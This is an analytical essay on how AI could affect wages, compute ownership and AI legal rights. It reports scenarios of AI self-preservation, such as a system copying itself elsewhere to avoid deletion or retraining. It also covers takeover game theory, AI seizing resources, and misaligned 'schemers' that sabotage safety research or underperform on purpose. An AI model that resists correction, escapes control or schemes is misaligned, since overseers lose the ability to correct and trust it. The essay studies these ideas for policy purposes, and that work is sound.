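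Findings about people's judgement have held up better than findings about speed or accuracy. The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues share almost no experiments and cover different kinds of AI, yet in both, teams did worse than the better partner working alone. The 19% slowdown was out of date within a year, and GPT-4's diagnostic scores don't show how well a model from late 2026 would do. The newer analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of its experiments probably used models well behind the current ones. Few researchers have yet tested people alongside agents that can work for a day unaided. In that setting, the person has to decide what to delegate and how much of a long piece of work to check.

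## What comparative advantage implies about pay and standing

An employer can gain by hiring a person for work that an AI system would do better, provided the compute is worth more elsewhere. But the fact that each side is relatively better at something, and can therefore gain from trading with the other, does not show that the two are partners of similar standing.

The first two steps usually hold, but the last one doesn't follow. In the invoice example, the freelancer would keep her comparative advantage even if the AI system became a thousand times faster at both tasks. Having a comparative advantage therefore doesn't show that the two are equals.

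### Income, rank and legal status

Standing can mean at least three things: how much a party earns, who directs whom at work, and what a party can legally do, such as own property, sign contracts or quit. Two parties can both gain from trade and still be unequal in any of these.

A small country that trades with a large one often gets most of the gain, just as the freelancer did when firms had more checking than she could handle. Its people may even be richer. But the large country would lose little if the trade stopped, which gives it more bargaining power in a dispute. The two countries are legally equal, with one vote each in the United Nations General Assembly. That equality didn't come from trade, because a colony with the same soil and skills would have had the same comparative advantage but no vote.

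A master carpenter who is better than an apprentice at everything still gains by leaving the sanding to the apprentice. They have equal rights as citizens, but the master gives the orders. Pay doesn't always follow rank. Football managers direct players who earn several times as much as they do, and in the mixed-team example the coordinators usually earned less than the specialists.

A worker can also produce large gains and receive none of them. Before the American Civil War, slaveholders hired out enslaved blacksmiths and carpenters and usually kept the wages. An enslaved blacksmith could have a comparative advantage at smithing just as a free one could. AI systems are in the same position in one narrow respect, since the companies that own them keep what they earn. Whether an AI system has interests that this could harm is a separate question. Legal rights for AI systems would change who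 receives the money, but not which tasks humans and AI systems have a comparative advantage in.

Rank may become the most visible of the three as agents take on longer jobs. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, a paper addressed to G20 ministers, warns that gaps in autonomy and income could widen if some workers direct agents while agents manage other workers. Economic models rarely determine who will be in which group. In Ide and Talamàs's hierarchy, a trainee who can't solve a problem takes it to an AI solver, as if to a help desk. The trainee's wage would be the same if the AI acted as a boss, handing out the problems and taking back the hard ones.

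### Pay once compute can do every job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what people would earn in an economy where people know how to do every job with some finite amount of compute, and where the stock of compute keeps growing. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, calls this knowledge AGI. It would come after the intermediate era, so the results describe where pay might be heading.

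The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples of likely bottlenecks include energy production, logistics and science. The amount of supplementary work could stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, without the price of that work rising excessively. Restrepo's suggested examples are hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics.

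A small example shows how pay changes. Suppose an economy has 80 drivers and 20 engineers, and everything it makes needs both kinds of work:

daily output = $400 × √(days of driving × days of engineering)

Without AI, output is $16,000 a day. In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker of the same kind would add to output, which is $100 a day for a driver and $400 for an engineer. Engineers earn more because they are scarcer.

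Now suppose that one unit of compute can do a day of either job. Once there are at least 60 units, the economy does best to divide its people and compute so that both jobs get the same amount of work. The formula becomes:

daily output = $200 × (units of compute + 100)

The 100 is the number of workers, now measured in compute. Before AI, extra drivers made engineers more productive and the reverse. Now people and compute simply add up. A worker of either kind contributes exactly as much as one unit of compute, so both earn $200:

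| Units of compute | Daily output | Driver's pay | Engineer's pay | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16,000 | $100 | $400 | 100% |
| 100 | $40,000 | $200 | $200 | 50% |
| 900 | $200,000 | $200 | $200 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $2,000,000 | $200 | $200 | 1% |

In general, a person who does bottleneck work earns:

pay = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to do the person's work

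People who can do several tasks earn the most from the one that would take AI the most compute, because doing it saves the most compute. How hard a job is for people no longer affects its pay. If compute cost $200 a unit, and a day of engineering took a quarter of a unit while a day of driving took four, engineers would earn $50 a day and drivers $800.

As Restrepo points out, the textbook theory of trade doesn't call for full specialisation. In the classic case of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but a large enough country makes both goods. Growing compute eventually puts AI in the large country's position, so it does every kind of bottleneck work, alongside any people who still do it. With 9,900 units of compute, having AI do only the driving and people only the engineering would produce about $179,000 a day instead of $2 million, because 20 engineers can't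 do enough engineering to match almost 10,000 days of driving.

Supplementary work may stay with people permanently because they cost less than the compute needed to replace them, not because they do it especially well. Suppose replicating an evening of live music takes $300 of compute. If so many musicians are available that the going rate is $80, nobody will spend the compute. If the rate rose above $300, AI would take over, so the cost of replacing musicians caps their pay.

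### Higher pay and a vanishing share

In the example, average pay rises from $160 to $200 while labour's share of income falls from 100% to 1%. The share falls because output keeps growing and pay doesn't.

Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AI as long as labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If eight drivers and two engineers, a tenth of each group, moved to a zone without AI, they would produce $1,600 a day, as they did before AI. If their wages in the AI economy came to only $1,500 a day, they would be adding only $1,500 to its output. Moving would then raise total output, so in an efficient economy they would already have moved. In fact they earn $2,000, so they add more to output where they are.

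The proof applies only to workers as a group. The engineers' pay has halved, so they would prefer the zone, where they could earn $400 again. But the drivers wouldn't go, because they would earn only $100 there.

Pay could also keep rising. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, which makes all production more efficient. If compute grows by 10% a year and ideas get harder to find at a rate that holds technological progress to 5%, output grows by 15% a year. Production workers' pay grows by 5% a year even though labour's share still heads towards zero, so a shrinking share is weak evidence that people are getting poorer.

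### People measured against the world's computers

How soon the share could become small depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. In the model, once AI does all the bottleneck work, labour's share can't exceed this limit:

largest labour share = human compute / (human compute + all computers)

"Human compute" is the compute that would replace everyone's work. Restrepo approximates it using estimates of what a human brain can do, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. For eight billion people, that gives between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. Restrepo puts all the world's computers at 10²¹, so human compute is at least 80,000 times larger and the limit on people's share is above 99.99%. On these figures, the limit doesn't constrain pay. The share vanishes only with the computing power of the distant future, for which Restrepo cites an estimate of 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

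The figure for computers is already well out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so the total is about 4 × 10²² operations a second, forty times Restrepo's figure. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that the largest sites represented 12 million H100s in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100s, or 9 × 10²² operations a second, although some of those sites were still under construction.

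The brain may also be a poor guide to how much computation an AI system needs to do human work. Besides doing that work, a brain maintains balance, helps regulate digestion, monitors its surroundings, and keeps running during sleep. An AI system only has to produce the work, and may do so with much less computation, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the amount of text that OpenAI's chips could generate in late 2025 with the amount GPT-5 would need to generate to do a person's daily work. This gives about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by that of a brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, gives only about 100,000. If 7 million is right, each worker needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second of chip capacity, including the capacity that normally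 sits idle.

The choice between these estimates matters enormously:

| Operations a second to replace one person | Largest labour share with the compute of mid-2026 | With 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (high brain estimate) | 99.999% | 99% |
| 10¹⁶ (low brain estimate) | 99.9% | 47% |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁴ (from GPT-5's output) | 92% | 1% |

The last row probably errs in the other direction. It covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, while the model requires a figure for the compute that a person's most demanding task would take. It also leaves out robots, which physical jobs would need.

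A thousandfold increase in compute might take six to eight years at recent rates. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of compute tripled in 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it can't keep growing this fast for long unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

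In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that compute will keep growing exponentially. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, and specialised AI chips eventually face the same physical limits. They cite a study which found that, for visual tasks AI could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

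Software and system design can make up for some of this. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Suppose such improvements halved the compute needed for both driving and engineering. Each unit of compute would then be worth twice as much, but the workers would do the work of only half as many units, so their pay would stay at $200 and labour's share would fall.

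### Objections to the model

Smith's argument leaves open whether demand for AI's work can keep up with the supply of compute. Restrepo answers this by assuming that doubling both labour and compute doubles output. In the example, compute is worth $200 a unit whether there are 100 units or 9,900. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, but a few years of shortage can't show that compute would keep its value after a thousandfold increase in supply.

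Thompson and colleagues object that other inputs, such as rare earth minerals, may run short, and that neither people nor compute can readily produce them. Each extra unit of compute would then add less than the one before, and pay would fall along with the value of compute. The argument about a zone without AI would also fail, since farmers there would need land that data-centre builders might value more.

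Restrepo accepts that the proof doesn't hold in this case, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. That is reassuring for landowners, but tenants could face both lower pay and higher rent.

Another objection is that Restrepo's formula converts work directly into satisfaction, as if people twice as rich wanted twice as much of everything. Thompson and colleagues point out that people shift their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. Richer people may also have enough of some goods, or want others because few people can have them. Pay could therefore be higher or lower than Restrepo predicts, and it would be higher if richer people wanted more of what humans provide.

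Workers also face losses during the transition to full automation. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but AI has already automated some work. Suppose the economy has 420 units of compute that can drive but can't yet do engineering. Driving is so abundant that engineers earn $1,000 a day while drivers earn $40, and total wages are $23,200. Then AI learns engineering. Output rises from $40,000 to $104,000, but every worker now earns $200 and total wages fall to $20,000. Workers as a group still earn more than they did without AI, but 14% less than they did just before AI learned engineering.

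The fall is sudden because AI's ability was the obstacle and the compute was already there. If AI can do the work but there isn't yet enough compute, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout and each worker's pay changes gradually. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, considers the sudden path closer to the present. Both are probably happening to some degree, since AI abilities have improved in jumps and compute has been scarce much of the time.

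All these wages depend on competition making employers pay workers what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues also point out that if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they could change the rules that make employers compete. People might then need government transfers to live well.

### Work that people want a person to do

Restrepo's limit on pay also assumes that enough compute can replace anyone. Restrepo asks whether patients would still insist on a person for the human touch if an AI therapist knew them perfectly, never tired and matched the best therapists in the world. In the model, a job that involves a human touch just takes more compute to automate.

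For some work, people seem to care who does it as well as how good the result is. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle spectators pay to see. People still follow human chess tournaments even though programs play far better. Buyers of handmade furniture may care who made it as well as how it looks, and a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel grief.

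If people always spent part of their income on work that only humans could provide, labour's share would never reach zero. If they spent 5% this way, that spending would rise from $10,000 to $100,000 as output rose from $200,000 to $2 million, and none of it would go to AI systems, however much compute was available. So the forecast that labour's share will vanish depends on whether this kind of demand lasts, which depends at least as much on people's tastes as on technology.

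People do give up a preference for human work when the alternative is good enough. A patient who prefers a human doctor might stop insisting on one if the AI made a tenth as many mistakes, and some people may come to admire machine-made art for qualities no human could have given it. Spending on human work may also go to very few people, as it does in professional sport.

People may also think that a human *ought* to do certain work, such as sentencing a defendant or deciding to fire a weapon. How long this belief protects jobs depends on the reason for it. If people want human judges because humans explain their decisions better, that reason weakens as AI explanations improve. If they believe that only someone who can bear responsibility should judge another person, making the AI more accurate doesn't address their objection. Even then, the human's work can be as little as spending ten seconds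 signing a decision.

A preference for human workers does not imply respect for them. A restaurant's customers might insist on human waiters because they enjoy having people serve them. This kind of demand supports workers' incomes while keeping their standing low.

### Who owns the compute

When compute is as abundant as in the last row of the driver and engineer example, who is rich depends very little on wages. Compute earns $1.98 million a day and labour earns $20,000. If all 100 workers owned equal shares of the compute, each would receive $19,800 a day on top of $200 in pay. If one of them owned it all, the other 99 would have only their pay. Doubling everyone's wage would give each worker another $200 a day, far less than the $39,600 a day from owning a fiftieth of the compute.

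Once there is more AI compute than human compute, an equal share of the AI compute earns a person more than working does. In the example, a day's earnings from each are equal at 100 units of AI compute. In the real economy, that point could be a few years away if GPT-5's output is the right guide, or more than a decade away on the high estimate of the brain's compute, even if AI compute keeps tripling every year.

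Ownership of AI compute is already concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own much less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that they rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so part of the revenue from their models goes to those companies.

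These five companies have many shareholders, including pension funds, so more people benefit than the companies' share of compute suggests. But Lichtenberg cites a warning from Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, that 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This may be a further problem for people in other countries, whose governments may find it hard to tax the income from those chips.

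Restrepo probably overstates how much owners would keep. In the model, compute grows by itself, so everything it earns is income for its owners. Real owners have to buy, power and replace chips. If competition kept the rent on compute close to the cost of supplying it, the lasting gains would go to whoever owned the things that are hard to make more of, such as advanced chip factories or sites with cheap power. Most people would still depend on owning something other than their own labour.

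Restrepo mentions that governments could spread the income by paying everyone a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Either policy would separate people's living standards from their pay.

Both need political support, and workers may have less power to demand it. In the example, if half the workers stopped work, output would have halved before AI but would fall by only half of one per cent with 9,900 units of compute. The title of Restrepo's paper refers to this loss of importance. A general strike would be a weak threat in such an economy, so people would have to press their claims through votes and their existing property and legal rights.

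## AI systems as parties to contracts

AI systems today have no property or legal rights, which people would have to rely on if their labour lost its bargaining power. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, and that people should want this for their own safety. Their argument is about moderately powerful systems that can plan strategically and have goals that partly conflict with people's.

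### The conflict under current law

Because AI systems are property, a company can delete or retrain them whenever it likes. If a system shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company has a strong reason to switch. The system can't pursue its other goals separately, because the company owns all of its time and everything it earns. A system that expected the company to replace it would have a reason to resist, perhaps by copying itself to computers elsewhere. Police and governments would side with the company, so the system would have to prepare to fight them too.

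Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For people, attacking includes shutting AI systems down or retraining them. For AI systems, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
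| People ignore AI systems | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 rather than 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 rather than 0 against one that attacks. The two sides are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation could be a different game, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They consider current AI systems too weak to play it, since people can still turn them off.

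Threatening to punish AI systems wouldn't help, because they would already expect the worst. A ban on deleting them might help, but only within narrow limits. Suppose people kept AI systems working for them but gave up part of the 5,000 they would gain from a one-sided attack to treat the systems better. They would have to give up more than 1,000, or the systems would do better by fighting, and less than 2,000, or people would do just as well by leaving the systems alone. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no amount would meet both conditions. People would also have to keep giving something up every day, so AI systems would have reason to doubt that the protection would last.

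### Why small contracts might work where a peace treaty fails

If people and AI systems signed a promise not to attack each other, it could not be enforced against a side that broke it and won. A victory by AI systems would leave no court to enforce the promise and perhaps nobody to sue, while people who won would have destroyed the only party with a claim against them.

A court can enforce a smaller bargain, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for some compute to use as it likes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they complete the exchange. Without a court, a side that takes what the other provides and gives nothing in return gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, so neither side risks trading. If a court makes a side that cheats pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

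Each contract puts only a little at risk, because AI systems would acquire compute one unit at a time and people would acquire vaccines one at a time. Neither side would have to trust the other with everything at once, and both would still be there after each contract to make another.

### Which rights, and which not

Contracts depend on two other rights. If an AI system had no property rights, its owner or a government could take whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue for deliberate harm, anyone could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted a bad deal. As an example of the harm insecure property can do, Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants couldn't recover a debt from someone in prison, so they became wary of Portuguese partners in general, which harmed people the Inquisition had never targeted.

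Companies already have all three of these private law rights, although they aren't human and their interests don't always match the public's. They are an imperfect precedent for AI systems, because a company acts through people whom a court can question, fine or imprison, and an AI system that owned itself might not.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold three other rights:

- A right to improve themselves, because AI systems might quickly become too powerful to need peace.
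- A right to reproduce, because a system can copy itself far faster than people can have children.
- A broad right to privacy, because people need to know how capable AI systems are, and wars often start when the two sides disagree about who is stronger.

They take no firm position on voting. Foreigners can enforce contracts in American courts without being able to vote in federal elections, so economic rights don't require political ones.

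Some governments are considering a legal form for AI agents. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) report in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that Delaware, where many American companies are registered, has proposed testing such a form in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new rules. A legal entity wouldn't by itself give an agent the rights that Salib and Goldstein have in mind, because people who owned the entity could still own its profits.

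### How long trade has to last

Each exchange brings each side 3, while a successful surprise attack brings the attacker 5,000. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than the attack would have brought. At one exchange a day, that takes about four and a half years.

This calculation treats a gain in four years as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting future gains would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is small. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, trading forever is worth:

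total value of trade = 3 / (1 − *d*)

| Value of each round relative to the one before | Value of trading forever |
|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 30,000 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 300 |

Trade beats an attack only if *d* is above 0.9994. Below that, even an infinite number of rounds isn't enough.

Whether 0.9994 is demanding depends on how often the two sides trade. With one exchange a day, it allows them to value next year's gains 20% less than this year's, which is a steep discount. With one exchange a month, it allows a discount of less than 1% a year. More frequent trade, or larger gains from each exchange, would make peace much easier to sustain.

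The discount also has to include the risk that trade will end. If each round carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will have nothing left to sell, the value of trade falls to 3,000, even for a perfectly patient side. This risk may matter more than impatience if the intermediate era is short. An AI system that expected people to be useful for only three more years could expect about 3,300 from daily trade, well below 5,000.

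The model also assumes, optimistically, that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned from trade. An AI system that won a war would more plausibly keep those earnings. Whenever it considered attacking, it would then compare 5,000 with the value of future trade alone, so a long history of peaceful trade would not protect people by itself.

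Trade could also break down if the two sides knew when it would end. In the last round, an attack would bring 5,000 and an exchange only 3, so both would attack. Expecting this, each would want to attack one round earlier, and so on back to the first round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

### Peace also requires trust

Rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium even if trade is worth more than an attack. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trying to trade, so neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

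The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. When trade is worth 5,001, a side should attack if it sees more than about a 0.1% chance that the other will. The threshold rises to 50% when trade is worth 6,000 and to about 83% when it is worth 10,000. Trade overtakes the value of an attack at round 1,667, but that is not nearly enough to secure peace. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far larger than that, and their argument holds only if they are.

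Some proponents also suggest granting AI systems rights early, before the systems are strong enough to demand them. People would be giving up profits, which would show that they were serious about peace. But the systems would benefit only if they were competent enough to avoid bad bargains. A customer once talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. Most American states let children cancel their contracts to protect them from bargains that are bad for them.

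The main worry about granting AI systems rights early is that the rights might be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would probably unite to override the rights if AI systems did something terrifying. That is reassuring, but the easier it is for frightened people to cancel the rights, the less reason AI systems have to rely on them.

Evidence from human conflicts gives some support to the idea that trade promotes peace. In a review that Salib and Goldstein cite, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the parties in these studies were all human, so they couldn't copy themselves, and neither side expected to become many times more capable than the other within a few years.

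### What each side could get by fighting

One can also judge whether peace will hold by what each side would expect to get from a war. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40%. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both. The remaining 20% is the bargaining range, the amount they can divide.

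The range looks very different if AI systems have a 90% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 5%:

| | Even odds, 20% destroyed | AI has 90% odds, 5% destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems expect from war | 40% | 85.5% |
| People expect from war | 40% | 9.5% |
| Bargaining range | 20% | 5% |
| People's share in a peaceful split | 40% to 60% | 9.5% to 14.5% |

Peace is still possible in the second case, but on much worse terms for people. If people owned half of everything, AI systems would expect to gain by fighting, even if the law recognised everybody's property. Property rights can keep the peace only if what each side owns roughly matches what it could take by force.

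Trade improves these terms because a war would end the trade. If peaceful trade made total resources 20% larger, AI systems would still need the equivalent of 85.5, but out of 120 instead of 100. People could then have up to 34.5, depending on how well they bargained.

The most dangerous time may be when power is shifting. Suppose people have even odds now but expect to be in the second column soon. They can expect 40% if they attack now, but at most 14.5% if they wait. AI systems could promise them 40% later, but by then the systems would be strong enough to do better by breaking the promise. People would therefore have a reason to attack first, which AI systems would have reason to expect.

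Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap because it increases the total instead of only dividing it. This works only if the increase is large enough. For people to end up with 40, trade would have to increase the total by 25.5% even if they received all of the gain, and by 56% if the two sides shared the gain from avoiding war equally.

Salib and Goldstein offer two ways to slow the shift. One is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Regulators could require them to report how they use their compute. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped a system gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. Such penalties are possible only if AI systems have something to lose.

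People could also get a better deal by making war more damaging to AI systems. A device that crippled the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover would harm AI systems far more than people. If it raised the share of resources destroyed in a war from 5% to 50%, AI systems with a 90% chance of winning would expect to end up with only 45% of the resources, so people could demand up to 55% in a peaceful split. The device would have to be credible and safe from accidents, and AI systems would have a strong reason to disable it before attempting a takeover.

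### Taking instead of trading

Stuart Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses a deliberately silly example to argue that comparative advantage offers no security. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI system saves 10.

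But the AI system could have made 500 videos with the energy that the person spent on one. If the person makes 100 videos a day, trade saves the system enough energy for 50 more videos, while seizing the person's supply would give it enough for 50,000. Armstrong concludes that, if the world lasted only that day, the system would try to seize the energy even with a one-in-50,000 chance of success. If we also count the trade it would lose by failing, the system would need a chance of about one in 1,000, which is still very low.

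A more capable AI system would have a stronger incentive to seize the person's energy. If it became ten times as efficient at both tasks, the day's trade would still be worth 50 videos to it, but the energy would be worth 500,000, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of seizing the energy would be worth as much as the trade. In this example, the value of what the AI could seize grows faster than the value of trade, although Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with people can become more valuable as AI becomes more capable, because the AI's time is worth more.

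The best reply is that an AI system that tries to steal and fails can lose more than the benefits of trade. If it owned enough energy for 50,000 videos and would forfeit it all by failing, it would need about even odds of success for theft to be worthwhile. Property can therefore deter an AI system as well as reward it. Armstrong accepts that people who already have strong protection can trade safely. The disagreement is over whether trade can provide that protection, and the example suggests that most of it has to come from what the AI system would lose if caught.

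Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that property rights would give AI systems a reason to trade rather than steal. An AI system of roughly human ability that wanted only to have as many paperclips as possible could steal them, but people might catch it and turn it off, and it would get no more. If it could own property, it would do better to earn money and buy them openly, and it would have less reason to hide what it wanted. Barnett sees such rights as an addition to monitoring and control, not a substitute.

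A commenter replied that the system would still break the remaining rules if doing so got it more paperclips. Letting it own property removes one reason to cheat, but it might still profit from a secret crime it had a good chance of getting away with. Barnett answered that rational opponents can usually find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. The commenter pointed out that such a bargain may be extortion. Paying an AI system not to do harm leaves both sides better off at the time, but the same system or another one can later demand more.

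Barnett is probably right that rights would make an honest life more attractive to many AI systems, including some with strange goals. But the commenter's objection means that rights wouldn't reduce the need to detect crime, and might increase it, because the systems would have money to spend on committing crimes.

### Wealth and copies

Rights that let AI systems earn and save might eventually let them buy enough power to win the war those rights were meant to prevent. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference with weak systems, which people can control anyway, or with extremely powerful ones, which don't need people. In their model, conflict with systems in between is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights only postpone it.

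That reply assumes the point that is hardest to establish, which is that people could not usually control moderately powerful AI systems without granting them rights. If they could, rights might add more danger than they removed. Suppose that without rights there is a 10% chance of conflict and a 40% chance that people would lose it, so the overall risk of losing to AI systems is 4%. If rights halved the chance of conflict but made AI systems rich enough to win 80% of the time, the risk would still be 4%. Salib and Goldstein recognise that delay could make a later conflict worse, which is why they attach duties to the rights.

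Contracts may also be hard to enforce when an AI system has many copies. The game has two players, people and AI systems, and Salib and Goldstein consider this realistic if many copies of the first such system share one goal and can coordinate. But courts punish particular parties, and a fine that ruined one copy would hardly matter to it if a thousand others kept pursuing the same goal. If the copies coordinated poorly, as agents in some experiments have, one copy's promise might not bind the others.

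The law could make every copy of a model liable for the others' contracts, much as partners in some firms are liable for one another's debts. One faulty copy could then bankrupt them all, so the copies would have a reason to watch one another. A ban on unsupervised copying would also help, but only if someone could find the illegal copies.

People don't act as a single player either. A company that shuts down an AI system receives all the benefit, while the danger of retaliation falls on everyone. One company could therefore start a conflict that most people would have paid to avoid.

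### Whether companies would build AI they don't own

A company that spends billions of dollars on training an AI system expects to keep what the system earns. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* suggests giving the company a share of those earnings instead. If a system cost $1 billion to build and would earn $2 billion after running costs, the company would need at least half to break even, and more if it also had to recover the cost of failed projects. A larger share would leave the system with less to gain from working well and bring the arrangement closer to ownership.

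The essay argues that freedom would also make AI systems more productive. A system that kept its earnings would have a reason to work hard and invent things. It could also move to wherever its work was worth most, whereas OpenAI is unlikely to let its best model do research for Anthropic. The essay cites a study that found abolishing serfdom raised Russian industrial output by 39% to 86%.

The comparison between AI systems and serfs is doubtful. A developer can train a system to work hard without pay, whereas a landlord couldn't change what a serf wanted. Companies already rent their models to millions of customers, so prices guide much of the models' work even though the models receive no money. The comparison is strongest for systems that have their own goals and deliberately do less than they can, especially on research whose quality is hard to check.

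The growth would also have to be large to make up for what people gave away. In the essay's example, AI systems end up consuming half of all resources, so people break even only once output is twice what it would otherwise have been. That would take about 70 years if rights added one percentage point a year to growth, and about 14 years if they added five. Windfall Trust proposes taxing large AI fortunes to limit inequality, which would let people break even sooner but leave the systems with less to gain from peace.

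Competition is a further obstacle. A company that gave up half of its systems' earnings would struggle against a rival that kept everything, unless free systems were much more productive. Rights would probably have to apply to a whole industry, and perhaps in several countries.

### Deals that don't need new rights

Some researchers propose paying AI systems for particular services without first changing the law. The main candidates are misaligned systems (those with goals their developers didn't intend) that are too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that such systems could help people stop more dangerous ones built later. An early system may want this too, since it can't assume that its successors will share its goals. A system with a good chance of taking over would ask for much more, perhaps a substantial share of control over the future.

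Doubt on either side can make a deal impossible. Suppose an AI system would provide a service for a guaranteed payment of $10,000. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that the developer will pay, it needs an offer of $50,000. The developer could still agree to that if it were sure of getting the service, which it values at $80,000. But if the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance of getting the service, it will offer at most $40,000, and the two can't agree on a price.

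AI systems have good reason to doubt that a developer's offer is real, because developers control what the systems see and often test them in invented situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that developers should sometimes refrain from lying to AI systems so that the systems can believe developers' promises. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes one version, in which developers would mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag and compensate systems they had deceived for a safety test. The tag would work only if developers never used it deceptively, which would rule out some tests that currently reveal bad behaviour.

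*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) considers promises to pay AI systems later. A system would agree to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People would pay it afterwards if they could verify that it had kept its word and would spend the money acceptably. The condition on spending protects the public but makes the payment less valuable to a system whose goals people might reject.

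Quicker deals need less trust, so *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours buying things that people can check immediately, such as evidence that a system sabotaged earlier safety research. A promise not to take over is much harder to buy, because nobody can confirm until later that the system kept it. The essay also points out that the people making an offer may have no authority to give a system what it wants. A small research group can't promise a share of the distant future, and even an AI company can't bind later governments.

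The time available for deals may also be short. If AI improves quickly, a company might go within months from controlling a system without offering it anything to facing one that wants more than the company can give. Some systems might instead want something that is very easy to provide, such as a high score on their training tasks. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that withholding this as a bargaining chip might be wrong.

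Badly designed payments could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to expose. A developer that offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming would give a system a reason to scheme and keep the records. Confessing could leave the system worse off, Salib told Transformer, because its developer might respond by retraining it or keeping it out of use.

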